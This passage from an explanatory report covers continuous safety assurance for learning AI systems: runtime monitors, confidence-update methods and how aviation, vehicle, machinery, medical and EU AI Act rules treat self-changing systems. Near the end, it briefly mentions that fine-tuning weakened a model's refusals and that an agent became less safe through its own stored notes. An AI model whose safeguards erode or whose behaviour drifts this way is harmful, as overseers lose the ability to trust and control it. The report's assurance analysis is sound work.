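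Zheng and colleagues propose building some of these checks into the components. For example, a pedestrian detector would report "unknown" or a degraded status instead of an ordinary answer when its operating assumptions fail, so that the rest of the system could respond.

### Finding the claims that a change affects

A large safety case can be slow to update. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, cite a survey that found engineers mostly update safety cases by hand, at high cost and with many errors. They propose attaching machine-readable labels to each claim. The labels give the condition that a run-time monitor checks, the minimum acceptable confidence (such as 0.95) and the estimated cost of renewing the evidence.

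Software reopens a claim if its condition fails or confidence in it drops too low. After a change to the system, an impact analysis sorts claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then decide which evidence to renew first, based on how much effort it takes and how important the claim is. Software can rerun proofs that take little effort, while people handle the high-stakes claims.

Only the part that operates before deployment has been built so far. The case study is a robot that visits four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. Its safety controller slows the robot at a warning level and stops it at a critical one. FDR4, a program that explores every reachable state of a model, checked 209 states of this controller and confirmed that the controller is deterministic and cannot get stuck.

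A second program, PRISM, calculates probabilities. In the model, the robot has a 1% risk of entering a forbidden zone on each move, so the risk over four moves is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. When an engineer saves the file that lists the properties to check, a plug-in reruns PRISM and rewrites that part of the safety case. If new data doubled the estimated risk per move, the result would rise to 7.8%. But the plug-in runs only when the properties file is saved, so an engineer who changed the 1% in the model would have to save that file too.

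One of the formulas also seems to be wrong. According to its description, warning-level radiation always makes the robot slow down, but the formula is true only if the robot is certain to encounter such radiation and be in slow mode at some point. Each move has only about an 8% chance of producing a warning-level reading, so most patrols never produce one. PRISM should therefore report the formula as false even if the controller works perfectly. The plug-in can keep the safety case consistent with the formulas, but a person still has to check that each formula expresses its claim.

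### Confidence that changes with every ten frames

Abeywickrama and colleagues leave open how to calculate the confidence score. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, offer one way. Subjective logic divides a judgement into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. After r successes and s failures,

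b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

Their example is a detector of traffic cones at motorway construction sites. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then add some uncertainty in case the test data were unrepresentative.

During operation, a monitor examines camera frames in groups of ten. A frame fails if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83 and no disbelief, while eight good and two bad ones give 0.67 and 0.17. The update has two steps:

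1. Add the group's successes and failures to those already recorded for the claim.
2. Move some of the claim's belief to disbelief, in proportion to the group's disbelief.

The second step is a deliberate penalty. With the first step alone, two bad frames would lower the test-based belief from 95.6% to 95.5%. If the second step multiplies belief by 1 − 0.17, belief falls to about 80%, and it takes about 755 clean groups to bring it back to 95%.

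The researchers tried the method in a driving simulator. When the detector missed several cones, probably because some hid others, belief fell and then slowly recovered. Belief rose steadily in a run without violations. A short night-time run left considerable uncertainty.

A warning signal can reasonably react strongly to a violation, but the resulting number is hard to interpret as confidence. If the penalty works as in the calculation above, belief in a detector that fails on one frame in a thousand will be only about 11% after 100,000 frames. Each penalty turns some earlier successes into disbelief, and later successes never fully offset this.

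The published procedure can also raise confidence in a detector without new evidence that it can find cones. It counts a frame with no cones as a success, so confidence would rise during an hour on a motorway without any. The procedure would also never record a failure for a detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame, although the claim rests on a test in which the original detector found 96%. Engineers could fix both problems by ignoring frames without cones and setting a stricter threshold for success.

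The assumption that groups of frames are independent is harder to fix. A car in a traffic jam might film the same six cones for ten minutes, and the footage would be hardly more informative than a single frame. The researchers plan to model this correlation. A real car would also need another way to find out which cones it had missed, because here the simulator supplied the right answers.

### Separate estimates for fog and clear weather

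A weakness that appears only in some conditions may not show in a single confidence score. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate record of successes and failures for each situation, such as rain at night, and weights the results by how often each situation occurs, much as in the earlier calculation for a pedestrian detector in fog.

The system may be unable to identify its current situation with certainty, so CUBICS divides each observation among the possible situations. If the system assigns a probability of 80% to clear weather and 20% to fog, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for clear weather and 0.2 to the count for fog.

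In a simulation with eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day, the estimates moved close to the true success rates over 5,000 cycles. A second test used an object detector and a validation set of 10,000 road photographs. The table shows how well the detector found people.

| Conditions | Found | Missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
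| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The detector did poorly in fog, which is not apparent from the overall figure of 65.3%. Herd and colleagues say this result could justify either restricting use in such conditions or collecting more data. Restricting use first seems wiser. If the 22 cases are independent, there is only about a 0.5% chance that the detector finds even half of the people in such fog. Some of the cases may come from the same photograph, which would weaken the evidence.

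The rule for dividing observations can also make a dangerous condition look far safer than it is. Suppose the detector fails 1% of the time in clear weather and 50% of the time in fog, and the system can only determine that there is an 80% chance of clear weather and a 20% chance of fog. A failure then has a 93% chance of having happened in fog, but CUBICS assigns only 20% of it there. Both estimates drift towards the overall failure rate of 10.8%. The simulation did not test this because the situation was always known, and the photographs came with weather labels. In a separate test, the researchers deliberately assigned some clear-weather results to fog or snow, and the estimates for those conditions became too optimistic.

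Herd and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The method never discounts old data, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. The number of situations grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 combinations, most of which would have few or no observations. The overall estimate also leaves out any situation that nobody defined.

### Letting software decide on a release

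The methods described so far produce a warning or an estimate, usually for people to act on. Xiaofei Zhao's AAAI-26 conference paper, *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes letting software make the release decision. Each dataset, model and tool has a machine-readable record of a safety property, its measured value, the evidence and the conditions under which it holds. Fixed rules combine these records, and a policy returns "go" or "no go". The aim is for assurance to keep up with developers who release new models weekly or even daily.

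The example is a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The collection starts with 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate, and developers add 2,000 that are 80% accurate. The software calculates the new accuracy without a test:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

This is correct for a document picked at random, but users don't choose documents that way. If half of their questions concern the new documents, the relevant figure is 87.5%. The calculation also can't show whether the new documents contradict the old ones.

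Suppose that, after release, a monitor checks a sample of 1,000 answers and finds the error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. The policy is to alert engineers when the rate reaches 3% and to restore the previous version when it exceeds 4%. But the likely cause is that users have begun to ask about topics the documents barely cover, so the previous version would probably be no better at answering those questions.

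Zhao accepts that some judgements can't be reduced to a number, and suggests that the policy could also require a signed expert review. The chatbot example illustrates the procedure but doesn't measure how well it works.

Automatic restrictions are easier to defend than automatic approvals, because wrongly slowing a fleet of vans makes deliveries late, while wrongly restoring a claim may get someone hurt. In the winter example, a rule that restored the claim after 1,000 good stops would probably have done so in spring, when the weather had improved but the vans still had worn tyres. The same failure would have come back the next winter.

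### Doubt that monitoring cannot remove

A monitor measures only what engineers thought to measure. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, recommend using causal models of the system and its surroundings to find gaps in the safety requirements. For the delivery van, such a model might link temperature and tyre wear to grip, and grip to stopping distance. Engineers who built it in summer would have had a reason to monitor the tyres before any van braked weakly.

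Burton and colleagues expect some uncertainty to remain because both the systems and their surroundings are complex. They therefore want engineers to review the safety argument repeatedly and be open about how strong or weak its claims are. A confidence score of 0.95 can mislead readers about that strength if they assume it covers dangers that nobody has identified.

Ratiu and colleagues raise a similar objection to their own approach, that perhaps no set of indicators is enough for a complex system in an open environment. They propose checking for accidents that occur without an earlier violation of a lower-level indicator. This would reveal a gap in the indicators, but only after the accident. A related check is for violations of higher-level claims that came without warning from lower-level ones. It could reveal the gap sooner if the higher-level indicators include near misses.

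Some parts of this approach exist as working software. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes an automotive system called SMIRK that combines a safety case with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) presents a proof-of-concept program that looks up, during operation, which of the system's defined operating conditions are relevant to its current surroundings. The evidence for the methods that update confidence comes from a simulator and a collection of photographs, and Ratiu and colleagues had yet to validate their indicators. None of these studies compares accidents or near misses in fleets that update their safety cases continuously with those in fleets that don't.

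## What do regulators and standards allow?

A developer with an up-to-date safety case may still need an authority's permission to change the product. How much the developer can change without asking again depends on what the authority approved. Controller D, for example, moves its braking threshold by 5 centimetres at a time in response to the driver. An authority could approve only the factory setting of 11 metres. It could also approve every setting from 9 to 13 metres, along with the tests each must pass, or approve the adjustment rule and accept whatever settings result. Most safety regulators approve fixed versions. The US medical regulator also approves planned ranges of changes. Approving a learning process is still largely a research topic.

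### Aviation

The FAA's 2024 roadmap calls a model "learned" if it stays static during operation and "learning" if it adapts. A learned model goes through safety assurance once, as part of the aircraft's design, and then comes under the same in-service safety programme as other equipment. The manufacturer may collect flight data, retrain the model offline and release a new version, but every version needs its own assurance. The roadmap acknowledges that this limits how often manufacturers can update the model.

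Nobody can assess every version of a model that changes in flight, so engineers would have to assure the learning process itself. The FAA describes such systems as "ongoing research topics" and suggests they may need new regulations, such as a requirement for periodic recertification. It wants the industry to first gain experience where failures do the least harm, for example in small drones and experimental aircraft.

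The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, took a similar position in a concept paper of March 2024. The paper covers models that are "frozen" when the agency approves them, and excludes online learning. Aviation gives each component an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA said it would initially accept even frozen models only at level C or below if they were trained on labelled examples, and only at level D if they were trained on unlabelled data. It cited limited experience with such models and the lack of agreed ways to meet some objectives at the highest levels.

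In June 2026 EASA (2026) published a proposed new issue of the paper and invited comments until 12 August. The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. A program can learn by trial and error in a simulator and be frozen before it is installed in an aircraft, so covering reinforcement learning does not in itself permit learning in flight. In a paper presented to Asia-Pacific authorities in September, EASA (2026) asks how operators will detect data drift and unexpected behaviour. That paper does not mention online learning or withdraw the 2024 exclusion.

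The concept papers are guidance, and binding rules are still being developed. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. A second proposal, expected in 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, would apply them to individual areas of aviation. Ryan's (2026) *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency was still moving towards such requirements in September.

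Manufacturers also lack an agreed industry method. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the United States and Europe, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main standard has two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed the standard as under development.

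The first edition mainly covers models trained offline. EUROCAE planned a separate report, targeted for June 2027, on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. A standard for aircraft systems that learn in flight will presumably come later.

### Road vehicles

UN Regulation No. 156, which applies in Europe and Japan among other places, governs software updates to vehicles. Manufacturers have to keep track of the software versions that matter for a vehicle's approval and check whether each update affects an approved function. If it does, they need the approval authority's agreement before releasing it. (In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.)

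An overnight update that set every car's braking threshold to 10 metres would clearly need this check. Controller D's adjustments fit the rule badly because they happen one car at a time, without anyone releasing an update.

### Machinery and "self-evolving behaviour"

EU Regulation 2023/1230 covers machines such as industrial robots and forklift trucks. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) gives 14 January, the date in the regulation's text before a correction.

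Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but the regulation requires an independent body to assess six categories. Two of them involve "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers machines with built-in systems that behave this way.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a frozen model counts. Read narrowly, the term covers only systems that continue to learn after delivery. This is the more natural meaning, because a frozen model doesn't evolve. The regulation's introduction also mentions machines that learn to perform new actions.

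On the broad reading, which Intertek (2025) defends, a model counts if training produced its behaviour, even if its parameters never change afterwards. Intertek argues that the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from training and is present in frozen models too. Intertek sells testing and certification and would gain business if regulators agreed, but its argument has some force. Very few machines learn in use, so the narrow reading would exempt almost all the neural networks that perform safety functions.

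The choice of reading also affects what manufacturers build. They can avoid this independent assessment by freezing the model if only continued learning counts, but not if all trained models count. Freezing makes testing easier in either case.

For machines that do learn in use, the regulation requires the manufacturer to define the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The risk assessment must also consider how the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve. A forklift that can adjust its braking threshold only to tested values might well meet these requirements, but one with a network that could learn anything probably would not.

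#### The 2026 amendment

Machinery with AI safety functions was also due to come under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. In June 2026 the Council approved the Digital Omnibus, a package that amended the Act, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The package removed machinery from the part of the AI Act that applies directly to high-risk products. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the machinery rules.

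In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026), Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani, two European trade union officials, object to the delay. They imagine a forklift with an AI brake that fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, and no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why.

The machinery regulation partly covers this case. It requires control systems with self-evolving behaviour to record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year. If the forklift's network is frozen, whether this duty applies may depend on the disputed meaning of "self-evolving", which may therefore matter to workers as much as the delay. The data is meant for national authorities that ask for proof of compliance, so a driver would have no obvious right to see it.

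### Medicine: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves many medical devices by comparing them with an existing one. A significant change to a device normally requires a new submission. The agency aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time the manufacturer takes to answer questions.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts:

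- A description of the intended changes, which should be specific and few enough to test.
- A protocol for making each change, including the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and the procedure for releasing the update.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another.

Suppose a program detects strokes in brain scans, and its maker expects hospitals to buy new scanners. The plan could allow retraining on images from those scanners. It might require the maker to test each new version on 500 fresh scans of stroke patients and show with 95% confidence that it detects more than 90% of strokes. A version that found 460 of the 500 (92%) would just about pass, because the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. A version that found 450 would fail, and the old one would stay in use. The plan could not allow retraining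 the program to detect brain tumours instead, because changes must stay within the device's intended use.

Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early example of a device with a predetermined plan for future changes. The FDA later said the plan was part of what made the device notable. The software shows the operator how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. In one supporting study, eight nurses without ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients, and the images were good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle in 98.8% of cases.

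The guidance asks manufacturers to state whether changes will be automatic or manual, and whether all devices will change together or each will adapt to its own hospital. So a plan could in principle cover online learning, but it would have to state the limits and tests beforehand, which is easier when the software adjusts one threshold than when it updates a whole network.

The law also addresses the moving baseline, a problem that also affects monitors. If another manufacturer compares its new device with one that has a change plan, the comparison must use the version the FDA originally authorised. A series of small declines under one plan therefore cannot lower the standard for the next product. The pass marks within a plan need a fixed minimum for the same reason.

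### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI used in recruitment and credit scoring and safety components of some regulated products. It allows these systems to continue learning after sale and has two provisions relevant to such learning.

Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its future inputs. Suppose a recruitment system interviews applicants only if it estimates that at least half of similar people would succeed in the job. Graduates of one college have a true success rate of 60%, but only two of the first five hired did well. The system estimates their success rate at 40% and stops interviewing them. It then gets no further results from that college, so it never corrects the estimate, however much data it collects from other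 colleges. A developer could break the loop by interviewing a small random sample of the applicants the system would reject.

Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The term covers a change of purpose or an unplanned change that affects compliance with the requirements. If a system continues to learn, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider set it out at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

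This resembles the FDA's plan, but the checks can be much weaker. The FDA reviews a plan before the manufacturer may use it. Under the AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess themselves, so nobody outside the company has to review the planned changes before release. Medical devices are an exception if existing law requires an independent assessment.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. Other new rules under the Act took effect on 2 December 2026 (THEMIS 5.0, *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again*, 2026), but Articles 15 and 43 do not yet bind providers of high-risk systems.

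Aircraft and cars have their own laws, which only have to take account of the AI Act's technical requirements. These requirements include the article on feedback loops but not the one on planned changes. An aircraft manufacturer therefore cannot rely on the Act to update a model without EASA's approval.

#### General-purpose models

Under the AI Act, providers don't need approval before releasing a chatbot's underlying model. Since August 2025, they have had to document the model and, for the most powerful models, assess and reduce large-scale risks.

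Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model remains the same model after any further training by its provider, however much it changes. If another company modifies it, that company becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. This threshold is convenient for assigning responsibility but is a poor guide to safety, because the fine-tuning on harmless data that weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals used only a tiny fraction of the original compute.

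A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed does more to keep assessments current. The companies commit to updating their report on a model when they have reason to believe that their earlier argument for acceptable risk no longer holds, and at least every six months for their most capable models. Neither rule requires them to freeze a model.

### Functional safety standards

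IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, predates the current wave of machine learning. It defines four safety integrity levels, and level 4 is the strictest. At levels 2 to 4, the 2010 edition advises against using AI for "fault correction" and against using systems that rearrange their own parts around a fault.

The entry concerns AI that corrects faults in a running system, and developers may use a technique that the standard advises against if they can justify it to the assessor. Engineers sometimes read the entry as a ban on machine learning, which goes too far. The rules on modification are a bigger obstacle to online learning. Engineers have to analyse the effects of a change to safety software before making it, then repeat the tests it affects. Controller D would need such an analysis for every 5-centimetre change in its threshold, unless its designers had treated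 the threshold as an adjustable setting and tested the whole range beforehand.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, tries to connect this tradition with AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: existing safety standards are sufficient.
- Class II: existing standards are not sufficient, but engineers can identify additional methods that would close the gap.
- Class III: nobody has yet identified methods that would be enough.

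The report separately considers what the AI is used for. A network that decides when to brake has a direct safety role, while one that only chooses a robot's route may affect safety indirectly, by triggering the emergency stop more often. The report also discusses the risks of changes in the data and in the relation between inputs and correct answers, and describes using simpler components to supervise the AI.

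Controller D's tested range probably belongs in Class I. A frozen pedestrian detector seems closer to Class II, and a large network that retrains without limits seems to belong in Class III. These placements are judgements, and the report contains no requirements that would settle them. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements, with separate parts for guidance and examples.

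### Nuclear power

Adelard, a British safety consultancy, examined AI for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). If a system learned continuously, the assessor would need proof that every possible change in its behaviour is safe. Adelard considers this "likely to be infeasible in most cases" and assumes pre-trained models in most of its analysis. It recognises, however, that continuous learning would help where a plant's data changes slowly and could let a system respond to operators' feedback.

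Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' certified updates don't yet contradict Adelard, because they guarantee performance only on average over old data. A nuclear assessor would also want to know how the system behaves in individual dangerous cases and under new conditions.

Adelard recommends looking at the whole system before the AI component. An AI that suggests when to replace a pump is easier to justify than one that controls the reactor, because engineers can check the suggestion before acting on it. Adelard's advice to the regulator is not binding.

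### How the rules would treat controller D

The table shows what each approach would probably mean for a product that adjusts one safety threshold by itself. The entries are interpretations, since no authority has ruled on such a product here.

| Approach | What it approves | A threshold that adjusts itself |
|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Each fixed version | A research topic |
| EASA concept paper of 2024 | A frozen model, below the two highest assurance levels | Outside the guidance |
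| UN Regulation No. 156 | A version and each relevant update | Unclear, because there is no release to check |
| EU machinery regulation | A machine within limits set by the risk assessment | Possible with independent assessment |
| FDA change control plan | A first version and a list of changes | Possible if the plan sets the range and the tests |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A system and the changes described at the start | Possible if documented, from the dates above |
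| IEC 61508 | A version, with an analysis of each change | Possible if engineers tested the whole range |

The "possible" entries become very doubtful for a neural network that retrains every night, because nobody could list the changes or test the whole range.

### Does stored memory count as learning?

Regulators mostly define a system as frozen if its parameters don't change. But an agent that writes notes for itself can become much less safe while its parameters stay the same, as happened in Liang and colleagues' experiments.

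It is unclear how the official definitions apply to such an agent. The FAA requires a learned model to be static in its operating environment. The model inside the agent is static, but the agent as a whole changes. The AI Act refers to systems that "continue to learn" after release but does not specify whether saving a note counts as learning. If it doesn't, the provider could treat the agent as unchanged while its behaviour shifts, and the rule on feedback loops for systems that continue to learn would not apply.

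Treating every stored value as learning would be too strict. Controller C stores an estimate of its sensor's bias, and conventional control systems have stored similar estimates for decades. A better test might be whether the stored information can change a safety decision, and whether the assessor examined all the values it can take. Controller C could pass that test, but an agent with free-form notes could pass only if something outside the agent limited its actions.

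### Fixed versions or faster updates?

The main argument for fixed versions is that test results, fleet experience and accident investigations all apply to the same system. Fixed versions also give engineers a chance to find a harmful change before release, and to withdraw it afterwards if they don't, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o.

The argument against this is that the world changes while the authority deliberates. The FAA makes part of this argument itself, pointing out that operational data can reveal deficiencies quickly. A manufacturer that has found a deficiency and tested a repair may still have to leave the old version in service until the paperwork is complete.

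A simple calculation shows what the dispute turns on. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 1 person in 1,000 when its training data is new, and drift adds r misses per 1,000 for every month that the data ages. If it takes L months to train and approve a version, and a new version comes out every T months, the data in use is on average L + T/2 months old. The average number of extra misses per 1,000 is therefore

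r × (L + T/2)

If r is 0.1, six months of preparation and yearly releases give 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 extra misses, which more than doubles the original rate. One month of preparation and quarterly releases give 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 extra misses.

More frequent updates create more chances to release a bad one. Suppose 2% of the quarterly updates are bad, each bad one adds 20 misses per 1,000, and the manufacturer withdraws it after a month. That adds an average of 0.02 × 20 / 3 = 0.13 misses per 1,000. The total for the fast policy is then about 0.38, still well below the slow policy's 1.2, even if the slower review catches every bad update.

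The slow policy becomes the safer one if drift is more than about seven times slower than assumed, or if a bad update can make the detector miss half of all pedestrians, which raises the average number of misses from bad updates to 3.3 per 1,000. A regulator who insists on long reviews is in effect assuming that conditions change slowly or that a bad update could be disastrous. This is reasonable for flight controls, but it seems less reasonable for software that helps a nurse position an ultrasound probe, because the nurse can often see that the picture is poor.

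Online learning takes the same trade-off further. A system that updates every night has almost no delay, but it updates about 90 times for every quarterly release. If each update has a 2% risk of being bad, nearly two of those 90 would be bad on average. To be as safe as quarterly releases in this respect, each nightly update would have to be about 90 times less likely to do harm, or the manufacturer would have to detect the harm 90 times faster.

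Predetermined plans look like the best available compromise for changes that developers can describe and test, because the authority does most of its work once and the manufacturer can then act quickly. They don't help with a danger that nobody foresaw. In that case, the operator can usually restrict the old version at once, as with the vans that slowed to 30 km/h in winter, while the authority reviews a new one. This restriction makes a slow approval process much less dangerous.
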